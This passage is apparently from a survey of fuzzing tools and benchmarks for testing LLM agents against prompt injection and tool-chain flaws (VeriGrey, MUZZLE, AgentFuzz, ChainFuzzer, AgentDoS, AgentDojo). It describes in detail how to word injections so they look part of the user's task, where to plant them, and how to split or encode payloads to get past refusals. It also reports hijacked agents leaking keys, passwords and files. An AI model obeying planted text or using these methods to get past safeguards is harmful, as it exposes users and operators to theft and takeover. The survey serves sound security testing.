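| Benchmark and model | Benchmark's own hand-written attacks | AgentVigil's starting templates | After fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
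| AgentDojo, o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv, GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

The fuzzer's attacks succeeded nearly twice as often as the hand-written ones, but much of that gain came from the collection of attacks it started with. On AgentDojo, the starting collection accounts for 25 of the 33 points gained, and ten rounds of fuzzing account for the other 8. On VWA-adv, the two contributed about equally. The starting collection also affects how much fuzzing can add. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with AgentDojo's own attacks, progress stopped after about four rounds.

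The five best templates from AgentDojo also worked on tasks that the fuzzer had never tried, with 65% success against o3-mini compared with 34% for the hand-written attacks. On two other models, they did worse than the hand-written attacks on new tasks, with 19% success compared with 25% against GPT-4o, and 4% compared with 8% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tester who switches to another model should therefore run the fuzzer again, because the old templates could make the new model look safer than it is.

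### VeriGrey: using the trace as feedback

VeriGrey, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, guides its search by which tools the agent calls and in what order, instead of by branch coverage. If the agent calls a tool it has not called before, or calls tools in a new order, the planted text has probably changed what the agent is trying to do. The fuzzer keeps that text even when the attack fails.

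The algorithm takes an agent, a user's task and a list of attacker goals, and runs as follows:

1. Wrap each tool in a few lines of code that log its name and arguments and then run it normally.
2. Write a starting text for each attacker goal by putting the goal into a fixed template.
3. Run the agent on the user's task once with each starting text, and store the traces.
4. Choose a text from the pool and decide how many mutations it deserves. It gets one for calling a new tool, one for a new step from one tool call to the next, and one for a new sequence as a whole.
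5. For each mutation, ask a language model to rewrite the text. The model receives the attacker's goal, a guess at the user's task, the old text and the trace that it produced.
6. Run the agent with the rewritten text.
7. If the oracle finds that the attacker's goal was reached, save the result as a vulnerability.
8. If not, compare the trace with all stored traces. Add the text to the pool if the sequence is new.
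9. Go back to step 4 until every goal has been reached or the budget runs out.

Step 5 rewrites the text using a strategy that Zhang and colleagues call context bridging, which makes the attacker's goal look like a necessary part of the user's task. For example, if the user wants a bug fixed and the attacker wants a secret file, the new text claims that the fix depends on the file's contents. The model uses the old trace to work out what to change. If the agent never strayed from the user's task, the text needs a better pretext, and if the agent strayed and then got stuck, the text needs clearer instructions.

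A real attacker would have to guess the user's task. This is easy with a security agent, because anyone who triggers an alert can assume the agent's task is to investigate it.

### A worked example

For example, the invented company's investigation agent has to investigate a failed login and write a report. The report is its final answer, so it does not appear in the trace. The attacker wants the agent to open the notes on an old case and send them to an outside website. With the starting text, the agent ignores the attacker and makes two calls, searching the logs for the login name and then for the source address. VeriGrey stores that trace and tries three more texts.

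| Planted text | Trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: same demand in more urgent words | search_logs(login name) → search_logs(source address) | Goal not reached, trace already known: discard |
| B: claims that the old case is needed for comparison | search_logs(login name) → search_logs(source address) → open_file(old case notes) | Goal not reached, new trace: keep |
| C: a mutation of B with more detailed instructions | search_logs(login name) → search_logs(source address) → open_file(old case notes) → fetch_page(outside website) | Goal reached: save as a vulnerability |

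A black-box fuzzer would record A and B as identical failures and might well continue with A. VeriGrey keeps B because the agent opened a file it had no reason to open. B has a new tool, a new step and a new sequence, so VeriGrey makes three mutations of it, one of which is C.

The arguments count as part of the sequence, which usefully distinguishes opening the old case notes from opening a suspicious attachment. But this can also fill the pool with irrelevant texts, because a trace counts as new if the agent happens to word a log search differently, even when the planted text had no effect. The problem would be worse for tools that take free text, such as one that sends email, because almost every call is unique.

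### How much the trace helps

Zhang and colleagues ran VeriGrey on all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, with at most 100 agent runs per task. Each task had 8.7 attacker goals on average, so each goal got about 11 runs. The success rate is the share of goals that the agent carried out at least once.

With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey reached 70.7% of the attack goals and the black-box baseline reached 37.7%. The "33%" improvement in the paper's abstract is therefore 33 percentage points, which means VeriGrey reached 88% more goals. The gains were smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash (10.6 points, from 36.8% to 47.4%) and Qwen-3 235B (14.1 points, from 67.6% to 81.7%). In each case the same model wrote the attacks and ran the agent, so a smaller gain could mean that the agent was more resistant or that the attacker was less able.

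AgentVigil's code was not available, so Zhang and colleagues built a simpler baseline inspired by it. This tool adds every mutated text to the pool and mutates each one once, without AgentVigil's scoring rule or its way of choosing templates. The comparison shows that VeriGrey beats a plain black-box fuzzer, but not how it would do against AgentVigil.

To separate the effects of the trace and the rewriting, Zhang and colleagues switched off one at a time, again with GPT-4.1.

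| Fuzzer | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 37.7% | 11.3% |
| VeriGrey without context bridging | 44.0% | 13.4% |
| VeriGrey without trace feedback | 59.6% | 21.6% |
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7% | 43.3% |

VeriGrey loses 26.7 points without context bridging (the paper reports 25.8, which does not match its own rates) and 11.1 points without trace feedback. Even without that feedback, it beats the baseline by 21.9 points, about two thirds of the total gain. A black-box tester can use context bridging too, because it requires only a guess at the user's task.

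The trace matters most for hard goals, which need more steps or more sensitive actions. On these goals, neither technique achieves much alone, but together they almost quadruple the baseline's success rate. A likely reason is that the agent may either refuse to start a hard attack or agree and then get stuck halfway, and the fuzzer can tell which happened only from the trace.

### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

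Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The agent could act without asking for approval. The user asked it to fix a bug and then check the fix with an outside security scanner, which the attacker controlled. The scanner returned the planted text instead of a scan result. The test covered ten attacker goals, five easy and five hard, with a budget of 50 runs for each group of five.

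VeriGrey reached nine goals and the baseline six. The difference came from the hard group, where VeriGrey reached four goals and the baseline one. The goals in this group involved files outside the project folder. Gemini CLI restricts many of its tools to that folder, but not its command line.

The attempt to steal the user's private login keys shows how the feedback helps. VeriGrey twice persuaded the agent to go along with the request, but the agent failed to carry it out. Each failed attempt used a new shell command, and a later attempt succeeded. Ten goals are too few to measure how large the advantage is, but this case is consistent with the AgentDojo results for hard goals.

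OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, can extend itself with skills that anyone may publish. Zhang and colleagues found 74 malicious skills among those that security scanners had flagged as malicious or suspicious. They chose ten whose harmful behaviour would be visible in the trace, and gave VeriGrey up to 20 runs per skill to find a rewritten version that worked.

| Model running OpenClaw | Original skills that worked | Rewritten skills that worked |
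|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Some of the successful changes were small. One original skill listed a malicious package as a requirement, and OpenClaw stopped because the package was missing. VeriGrey rewrote the skill to make installing the package its first step, and OpenClaw installed it. In another case, VeriGrey added a remark that the skill needs no manual intervention. OpenClaw identified the skill as a likely attack but kept running commands without asking the user, and eventually ran the attacker's command.

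This test had no black-box baseline, so it cannot show how much the trace contributed. The ten skills were also not a random sample, and eight of them aimed to install a malicious package. The result still shows that a model's refusal of today's malicious skills is weak evidence that it will refuse slightly improved ones.

### Choosing a place on a web page

AgentDojo predefines the places where an attacker can plant text. On a real website, the attacker has to choose between a title, a description, a comment and many other places, and text that could hijack the agent will fail if it is planted where the agent never reads it.

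*MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, uses the agent's behaviour to choose where to put the attack text. The system first runs the agent on the user's task with no attack and records everything that passes between the agent's software and its model. A language model then ranks the page elements the agent looked at. An element ranks higher if the agent is likely to see it, if an ordinary user can write there, and if it has room for long text. MUZZLE also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a normal task, to learn which steps it takes on that site.

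Next, MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked element and runs the agent again to find where the placeholder appears in the model's context. It can then test each candidate text without a full run, by inserting the text at that point and generating only the model's next step. Finally, it puts the most promising text into the page and runs the agent in full.

When an attack fails, MUZZLE checks whether the full text reached the model's context. If it did and the agent ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites the text. If the text was missing or cut short, MUZZLE moves to the next element on the list. Neither AgentVigil nor VeriGrey distinguishes between these cases. Syros and colleagues describe their attacker as black-box, but MUZZLE records the traffic between the agent and its model, which most testers would call grey-box access.

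The best places to plant the text were usually comments and replies. On a simulated forum, new posts sank in the feed before the agent saw them, but replies to existing posts stayed in view. In one attack on the forum, a reply told the agent to verify its task on another page, where the agent entered the user's password. This worked in four of five runs with GPT-4o, although the model often hesitated when the text asked for the password directly. In another attack, a reply on a shopping site led the agent to log in to a separate database application and empty its table of orders. That worked in two of five runs, and only after several rounds of revision.

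Syros and colleagues report 44 distinct attacks. That number equals the successful runs out of 100 in their main tests, and many of those runs repeat the same goal on the same site, so the attacks do not represent 44 separate flaws. None of the agents had a dedicated defence against prompt injection.

The evidence for the ranking step is weak. With the revision loop switched off, the full system succeeded in two of five runs, while every version that used a random or fixed element failed all five. The fixed element was a bug report's title, which was too short to hold any of the attack texts. A plain text in the best-ranked element also failed all five times. These results suggest that placement and wording both matter, but the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance.

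*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) assumes the attacker controls the entire page, as they would after luring an agent to their own website. MUZZLE's attacker, by contrast, mostly adds comments to other people's websites. Cohen's fuzzer starts from 248 page templates and uses a language model to vary them. The model can change the wording, move the instruction (for example, from the visible text to a hidden element, a code comment or the web address), or split it between several places.

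The fuzzer opens each page in a fresh browser tab and lets the agent read it. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a forbidden action, typically clicking a link that no user asked it to click. The fuzzer sends the result back to the language model along with the agent's reply, which may explain why an attack failed. For example, if the agent replies that it cannot find the link, it accepted the instruction and the fuzzer only has to fix the page.

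Counting clicks makes false alarms very unlikely, but the fuzzer could miss attacks that work through the agent's text output. Cohen considers page summaries especially risky, because a hijacked agent could, without clicking on anything, add a scam link to a summary that the user trusts.

Cohen's numbers are no guide to real products. The abstract states that AI browsers and extensions failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth round, but the body of the paper calls these figures illustrative and projected. The agent in the demonstration was a simplified one that Cohen built for the purpose. (Cohen also discusses AgentVigil, under its other name, AgentFuzzer.)

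In the invented company, a log field is the equivalent of a page element, so the placeholder method would transfer easily. A tester could put a harmless marker in the login name, the file name and the email subject, and check which markers reach each agent's context in full. It would then make sense to focus the fuzzing on the fields that held those markers.

### When a fuzzer finds nothing

Some of the attacks above failed more because of the test's limits than because the agent resisted them. Bug-report titles looked safe in the MUZZLE test because no attack text fitted into them, and nine of ten malicious skills looked harmless until VeriGrey rewrote them. A weak fuzzer can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that repeats the user's request after every tool call. In a sample of AgentDojo tasks, it cut the black-box baseline's success rate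 from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%.

An oracle can also miss an attack that partly succeeds. The one goal that VeriGrey did not reach on Gemini CLI was to install a scheduled job that downloads and runs a program from the internet. In one run, the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's program but did not schedule it, and the oracle counted this as a failed attack. MUZZLE catches some of these cases by recording partial attacks, where the agent adopts the attacker's goal without completing it. In five runs with GPT-4o, attempts to make a code repository leak its activity produced four partial attacks and no complete ones.

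An agent may also respond differently to the same text each time. VeriGrey runs each new text once, so a text that hijacks the agent in one run out of ten will usually fail its only test. VeriGrey may still keep the text if the trace shows the agent did something unusual, but a black-box fuzzer has no trace to check. An attacker with unlimited tries can repeat the text until it works.

If a fuzzer finds no hijack, the result shows only that this version of the agent, with these tools, resisted the texts that were tried, in the places they were planted, for that number of runs. The result is stronger evidence if the same fuzzer, with the same budget, succeeds against a version known to be vulnerable, because this shows that the test can detect a hijack. Testers should also check how often the planted text reached the model and whether the last runs were still producing new traces. If they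 were, the budget ran out before the fuzzer had finished exploring what the agent might do.

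## How are flaws in the software around the model found?

The fuzzers described so far look for text that changes the model's decisions. Other fuzzers test what the surrounding software does with the model's output. They could find the flaw in the invented company's log search, which lets part of a file name run as code.

Security researchers call this a taint-style flaw. Data is tainted if an outsider controls it, and it stays tainted as the program copies it, until some code checks or cleans it. The program has a flaw if tainted data can reach a sink, a function that does something dangerous with its input, such as running it as code or as a database query. Web applications have had such flaws for decades, but in an agent the data passes through the model on its way to the sink.

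*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes chatbots that answer questions from a database. The model turns the user's request into a query in SQL, a database language, and the software runs it. An attacker doesn't have to write any SQL, so a filter that looks for SQL in the user's message can miss the attack. These flaws are common enough that *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a benchmark of 116 vulnerabilities in and around software that uses language models.

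### A search tool that runs code

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, give a simplified example from a popular open-source agent. The agent has three tools: a document search, a web search, and a document search that also checks permissions. The attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker sends the agent a message that asks for a document search with a permission check and supplies a search term.
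2. The model chooses the matching tool and copies the search term into the tool call.
3. The software looks up the tool by name and runs it with that term.
4. The tool checks whether the term contains a certain keyword. If so, it splits the term at a colon and passes the second part to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.

In the example, the second part is a harmless command that prints a number. An attacker could replace it with code that takes over the server. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

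If they had instead switched to a model that refuses suspicious search terms, the attack might have stopped working, but the tool would still have passed part of its input to `eval`. An attacker could reword the attack to get past the model, or the developers might later switch to a cheaper model that refuses less. A lasting fix has to change the tool. For a calculator tool, Liu and colleagues recommend replacing `eval` with a function made for arithmetic.

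### AgentFuzz: aiming at one line of code

Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz to find such flaws automatically. (It is a different tool from AgentVigil, whose other name is AgentFuzzer.) AgentFuzz does directed grey-box fuzzing, which means that the fuzzer picks a line of code in advance and favors inputs that seem to bring the program closer to it. It works as follows:

1. Search the agent's source code for calls to functions on a prepared list of sinks. The list covers functions that run code or system commands, query databases, fetch web addresses or fill in templates.
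2. Trace each call backwards to find the functions that lead to it. The result is a call chain, such as a permission-checking search that leads to `eval`.
3. Give the names in the chain to a language model, which infers what the tool does and writes an ordinary request for it. For a chain from "calculator" to `eval`, the request could be to work out a sum.
4. Send the request to the agent, record which functions run, and score the request.
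5. Mutate the request with the highest score and try again, for up to five minutes per sink call.
6. Once a request reaches the sink, insert a harmless probe, such as a command that prints a number, and check whether it arrives there.

The function names are useful because the model chooses tools by their names and descriptions. A request that fits the vulnerable tool's name has a good chance of making the agent call it.

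With the published settings, the scoring rule is

score = 0.5 × meaning + 0.5 × (1 ÷ distance) − 0.2 × s − 0.1 × c

Meaning is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the target call chain. Distance is the number of steps in the code from the closest function that ran to the sink. The last two terms lower the score each time AgentFuzz picks the same request (s) or the same call chain (c), so that it tries others too.

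In one example, two requests are aimed at the permission-checking search. The first makes the agent use the plain document search, which gets 8 for meaning, and the second makes it search the web, which gets 2. Neither run touches the known path to the sink, so AgentFuzz treats both distances as infinite and the distance term is zero. If AgentFuzz has picked the first request twice and the second once, their scores are 4.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 3.3 and 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. AgentFuzz continues with the first, although distance alone could not separate them. Infinite distances are common because agents often look up a tool by name while they run, and a program that only reads the code cannot determine which tool that will be.

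AgentFuzz has two mutators. If the agent used the wrong tool, the functionality mutator has a language model rewrite the task, guided by earlier attempts and their results. If the agent used the right tool but the tool rejected the input, the argument mutator changes the data. In the search example, it finds that the run stopped at the keyword check and uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying given conditions, to work out a search term that would pass. It then finds the longest piece of text that the old argument shares with the request, and replaces that text in the request with the new value.

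### What AgentFuzz found

Liu and colleagues used AgentFuzz to test 20 popular open-source agent applications with web interfaces, all running GPT-4o. The tool examined 828 sink calls and reported 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 applications, including AutoGPT and Microsoft's TaskWeaver. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. By publication, the flaws had received 23 CVE identifiers, which are catalogue numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities.

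They also switched off parts of AgentFuzz to see how much each contributed.

| Version of AgentFuzz | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Full version | 34 |
| Distance score only, no meaning score | 27 |
| Random choice of which request to mutate | 26 |
| No mutation | 25 |
| Starting requests from older tools instead of function names | 19 |

Good starting requests mattered most, as they did for AgentVigil. About three quarters of the flaws were found without any mutation. The distance score on its own was hardly better than picking at random. It also has little influence in the full version, where it adds at most half a point (for distances of one step or more), while meaning can add up to five points.

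The main comparison was with LLMSmith, an earlier tool that analyzes code without running the agent. Only 10 of the 342 flaws LLMSmith reported were real, and AgentFuzz also found all 10. Many of the false alarms involved sinks whose input the user could not control, or inputs the developers had already restricted.

The comparison is less one-sided for missed flaws. LLMSmith missed 25 flaws in the researchers' reference set, but 16 of these involved functions outside its list of three sinks. With a longer list, it might have caught many of them.

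The model itself is another obstacle for tools that only read code. According to *Sightline* (2026), such tools either treat the model's output as opaque and lose track of all data that passes through it, or treat all output as tainted and raise alarms about data that the model never used. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) tries to predict, for each model call, whether an attacker's text can reach a particular sink. AgentFuzz avoids the problem by running the agent and observing what reaches the sink.

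### ChainFuzzer: flaws spread over several tools

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools in a row. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, writes it to a file and executes the file. Together, these steps let whoever wrote the web page run code on the user's machine. Each step makes sense for the task, and a test of any single tool might find nothing wrong.

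ChainFuzzer would find this chain by working backwards:

1. It reads the tools' code and finds that the execution tool passes its input to a function that runs code. This makes it a sink tool.
2. It looks for tools that could supply that input. The execution tool can run a file that the writing tool saved, the writing tool can save what the download tool returned, and the download tool can fetch an address from the search results. A language model then discards chains that no realistic task would need.
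3. It writes a step-by-step request for the whole chain and runs the agent. Suppose the agent passes the text of the patch to the execution tool, which expects a file name. ChainFuzzer sees the mismatch in the trace and adds an instruction to use the saved file.
4. It repeats the repair until the agent completes the chain in five runs in a row.
5. It puts a test payload into the search result or the downloaded page and checks whether the payload reaches the function that runs code and takes effect.

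The link between writing and executing is the hardest to see because the data passes through a file rather than directly from one tool's output to another's input. Databases and caches can connect tools in the same way.

Wu and colleagues used ChainFuzzer to test 20 open-source applications, which had 998 tools in total, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. ChainFuzzer identified 199 sink tools and 2,388 candidate chains, and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the applications. Of the 365 flaws, 302 needed more than one tool. The payload came from the user in 225 of the 365 and from outside data, such as a web page, in the other 140. Flaws exploited through outside data matter more for security agents, because attackers usually write the data these agents read and cannot prompt them directly.

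In a sample of 200 chains, with ten runs each, prompt repair raised the share of runs that completed the chain from 27.05% with the first request to 95.45%. Without it, ChainFuzzer would have confirmed only 96 flaws.

But the repair also makes the findings harder to interpret, because ChainFuzzer tunes the user's request until the agent follows the chain reliably. An attacker who controls only a web page can't change that request. The 140 flaws from outside data show that the attack works once the agent takes that path, but not how often ordinary requests lead it there.

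ChainFuzzer's total of 365 flaws also needs some care, because there are more flaws than sink tools. Many flaws must therefore share a sink tool, and one fix there might remove several. Some tools exist to run commands, and for command execution ChainFuzzer counts a success as soon as the payload influences a command. Whether that is a flaw depends on who sent the payload. It is a flaw if a stranger can run commands on a company's server, but not if a user runs them through an agent on their own laptop, where they could already do so. Wu and colleagues report no CVE identifiers or confirmations from developers, so their count is less certain than AgentFuzz's.

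### Testing past the model's refusals

GPT-5.1 often refused or weakened the test payloads. ChainFuzzer then retried the same request with the payload in a different form, for example split or encoded. In Wu and colleagues' test of 100 confirmed flaws, with five attempts each, the original payloads worked in 18.2% of attempts and the altered ones in 88.6%. This sample favors the altered payloads because ChainFuzzer had already confirmed these flaws with their help. The result for the whole test is more informative, with 365 flaws confirmed when ChainFuzzer could alter payloads and 132 when it could not.

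A tester who stopped at the first refusal would therefore have missed nearly two thirds of the flaws. Testing past refusals makes sense because a real attacker would also try again. Developers also rely too much on refusals. Liu and colleagues found that agent developers often tell the model to reject dangerous requests where older software would check the input in code. TaskWeaver's prompt did this, but AgentFuzz still found an exploitable flaw in TaskWeaver.

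Their results also show which flaws a model's refusal can hide. To exploit the 34 flaws, the researchers replaced the harmless probes with malicious payloads. Of the 20 flaws that let an attacker run code or commands or misuse templates, 14 then needed a simple prompt injection to get past the model. None of the 14 flaws involving database queries or web requests needed one, probably because a request to fetch an address looks harmless.

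This kind of testing can exaggerate the immediate danger. A flaw that anyone can exploit with a plain request is more urgent than one that takes many attempts to get past the model. AgentFuzz's approach seems better because it tests the software and the model separately. It first checks whether the software is flawed by using a harmless probe, which the model has little reason to refuse. The researchers then test whether the model would stop a real attack. Developers need the first result to decide what to fix and the second to decide how quickly.

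*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studies how tool descriptions can make a model less likely to trigger such flaws. It rightly presents this as a complementary defence, because the dangerous function stays in the tool.

### AgentDoS: filling the memory or the disk

An attacker can also stop an agent from working by using up its server's memory or disk space, which is a form of denial-of-service (DoS) attack. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Luo, Dai and colleagues, presents AgentDoS, a fuzzer that looks for flaws that allow such attacks.

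How an attacker would do this depends on how long the agent keeps its data:

- Short-lived data disappears after one reply, so a single request has to exhaust the server, for instance by loading a huge file into memory.
- Long-lived data, such as the chat history, stays until the session ends. An attacker can keep adding to it within one session.
- Full-lifecycle data is never deleted, so it builds up over many sessions.

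In Luo and colleagues' main example, an agent can download files for tasks such as literature reviews. Its developers limited the number of messages per session and stopped each download after 30 seconds, enough time for about 300 MB. But the agent never deleted the files, and an attacker could avoid the message limit by opening new sessions. About 34 such downloads would fill a 10 GB disk.

AgentDoS first reads the code to find operations that store data and works out when the agent deletes that data. It drops operations that have a size limit or that users cannot influence. It then writes and mutates requests much as AgentFuzz does, but also scores each request by how much memory or disk space it uses. Once a request reaches the target operation, a second mutator tries to increase that use, for example by pointing the agent to very large test files. AgentDoS stays in one session for long-lived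 data and opens new sessions for the other two kinds of data. A test succeeds when the agent stops responding.

AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents, and 15 of the flaws have CVE identifiers. Each agent ran on only the minimum hardware it required, so an attack on a larger server would take longer. AgentFuzz, given the same targets and the same test for success, found only 3 of the 38 known flaws. For 30 of the 35 flaws it missed, its requests reached the right code but did not use enough memory or disk space.

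The model's refusals offer little protection here, because a request to download and summarise a file looks normal. An attacker can also fill all but the last few megabytes of the disk, so that an innocent user fills the rest and appears to have caused the crash.

Size limits and automatic deletion work better. AutoGPT now allows 100 MB per download and 1 GB per run, and deletes the files afterwards. But limits that are too strict could stop an agent from finishing a legitimate task with many files.

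Luo and colleagues considered only attackers who can send requests to the agent, but a security agent could have the same problem with data it collects automatically. The invented company's four agents share a memory of past cases, and each failed login may add a case. If the software never deletes old cases, an intruder might fill the disk through failed logins without sending a request to any agent.

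### What the three fuzzers miss

| | AgentFuzz | ChainFuzzer | AgentDoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of flaw | Text reaches a dangerous function | Same, often through several tools | Requests exhaust memory or disk |
| Source of the attack | User | User or outside data | User |
| Model running the agents | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 |
| Applications with flaws | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Flaws found | 34 | 365 | 36 |

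AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and AgentDoS all find their targets by reading source code, so an outside tester cannot use them as they are on closed-source commercial agents. The companies that make those agents could run the tools, but customers would have to trust the results. Luo and colleagues suggest that a black-box version of AgentDoS could use slow responses as a sign of heavy resource use. AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer have no equally obvious substitute for source code, because an outsider usually cannot see which function received the text. Even an open-source agent may call remote services whose code the tester cannot read.

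The fuzzers also miss flaws in code that they can read. Liu and colleagues checked 83 of the sink calls that AgentFuzz had not reported and found one real flaw. If that sample is typical, the 794 unreported calls contain about ten. Luo and colleagues found two flaws in a sample of 103, which suggests nearly 40 among the remaining 1,989 operations, more than AgentDoS found in total. These estimates are very rough because they rest on so few cases. Still, the published detection rates of 97% for AgentFuzz and 95% for AgentDoS are probably too high, since they count only known flaws.

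AgentFuzz tests one message at a time, so it missed a flaw in Devika, a coding agent that stores part of a message and passes it to a sink only after the next message. AgentDoS found three flaws in another agent, SuperAGI, but missed a fourth. SuperAGI deletes the files in its working folder after each session, but a specially written file name can place a download outside that folder, where it stays. To find this flaw, a fuzzer must look for unsafe file names and growing disk use together.

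A larger gap is harm that involves no dangerous function. If an intruder's text leads the response agent to block an important customer, the tool receives a valid address and works as intended, so no list of sinks would flag the call. A tester needs a fuzzer that monitors the agent's tool calls, such as VeriGrey, and an oracle that specifies which addresses the agent should not block.

*OTora*, a red-teaming system, makes an agent reason for longer or call more tools than necessary while still completing its task correctly. A triage agent that spends an hour on each alert gives an intruder time to work, even if every verdict is right. AgentDoS would probably miss this kind of attack because it measures only memory and disk space.

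## What makes a sandbox test of an agent trustworthy?

A fuzzer's findings depend on where it runs the agent. The agent has to behave in the test environment much as it would in real use, and the oracle has to recognise a successful attack. Isolation has to keep a hijacked agent away from real systems. A test can be realistic or well isolated without being both, and one that is too crude may reveal nothing.

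### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Several of the fuzzing results above come from AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, pair a user's task with an attacker's task in one of four simulated settings. In the banking setting, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. A test runs as follows:

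1. The software fills the setting with invented data, such as emails and past payments. Some fields that outsiders could realistically write to contain a placeholder.
2. The attack puts its text into the placeholders.
3. The agent works on the user's task. Its tools read and change the data, so an appointment that it deletes is gone when it next opens the calendar.
4. A program looks at the agent's answer and compares the data before and after the run, to decide whether the agent completed the user's task.
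5. A second program checks whether the agent reached the attacker's goal.

Each user task meets every attacker task in the same setting, which gives 629 pairs in the first version.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
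| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) used a version of AgentDojo with 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks. The extra pairs probably came from the US government's version, *agentdojo inspect*, which added workspace attacks that steal large amounts of data. AgentDojo later adopted these attacks. Eight more attacker tasks, each paired with 40 user tasks, would add 320 pairs, which is the whole difference. AgentDojo scores in different papers may therefore come from different tests.

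AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Useful work without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
- Useful work under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success is the share of pairs in which the agent reaches the attacker's goal.

Attack success is hard to interpret without the other two measures, because an agent that refused every task would score zero. In a test with GPT-4o by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, an injection detector cut attack success from 57.7% to 8.0%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 83.0% to 41.5%. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a similar loss with a detector and attributed it to false alarms.

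An agent may also resist an attack only because it lacks the skill to carry out the attacker's task. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes WASP, a test of agents that use websites, in which attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. WASP's creators called the agents' remaining protection "security by incompetence". *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can check for this problem by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails then too, its failure under attack is not evidence that it resisted.

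AgentDojo's original scores are out of date. In 2024, attackers reached their goal in less than 25% of test cases against the best agents, using a generic text not fitted to each task. Attack texts generated by the fuzzer VeriGrey later reached most of the goals with GPT-4.1, though the fuzzer had several tries at each. AgentDojo is still in use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models from six providers on it to study whether comparisons between models hold when the test conditions change.

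### Simulated, fixed and real tools

AgentDojo's designers had to program every tool. ToolEmu avoids this work by using a language model to generate each tool's reply, and a model also scores the run. This suits ToolEmu's original purpose of testing how agents handle vague instructions. It suits injection tests less well because the attack text also reaches the model that simulates the tools and may manipulate it, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a simulating model cannot reproduce every side effect. For example, a simulated firewall might report an address as blocked and later show new traffic from it.

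*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of attack than AgentDojo, including attacks through the system prompt and memory. It has ten scenarios and more than 400 tools, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tools. Across 13 models, the highest average attack success rate was 84.30%.

That figure is hard to take at face value. In this benchmark, the agent splits each task into two steps and picks tools for each. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the software then adds the attacker's tools to the selection, even if the agent did not pick them. When they let GPT-4o choose freely from a list that still contained the attacker's tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. Zhang, Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can add tools to the agent's toolkit, for instance through a public catalogue, but getting a tool into a catalogue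 is much easier than forcing it into the agent's selection.

The benchmark's measure of useful work is also weak. The tools return the same reply whatever the agent asks, and the score depends only on which tools the agent called. Llama 70B got a perfect score by calling every tool at every step. InjecAgent, another widely used benchmark, also returns fixed replies and does not measure useful work. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using scores from either benchmark, and this seems right.

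Newer environments are closer to real work. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a real command line inside a container, where it fixes bugs, installs packages and deploys software. It has 40 tasks and 56 attack scenarios, with attack text in places such as file names, configuration files and program output. In 26,220 runs without defences, the attack success rate averaged 19.6% across 19 models and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% for individual models. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also much older and smaller ones, so the average does not describe the most capable current models.

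These rates also apply only to the simple agent software that Nguyen and colleagues used for the main test. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore recommends that any security claim state the versions of the model and the surrounding software, the agent's permissions, its computing budget and exactly which parts of the system the test treats as trusted.

### How to decide whether an attack worked

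Even AgentDojo's programmed checks can be wrong. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some attack texts replaced data that the user's task needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could have paid it correctly. Other checks were too strict. In one task, the agent had to send a colleague the summary of an article. The check required exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sent a correct summary and a second message failed.

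After repairs to the tasks and checks, GPT-4o's score for useful work under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Part of this rise may depend on how useful work is defined. If the attacker caused the second message, there is good reason to fail the agent under AgentDojo's original rule that useful work must have no harmful side effects.
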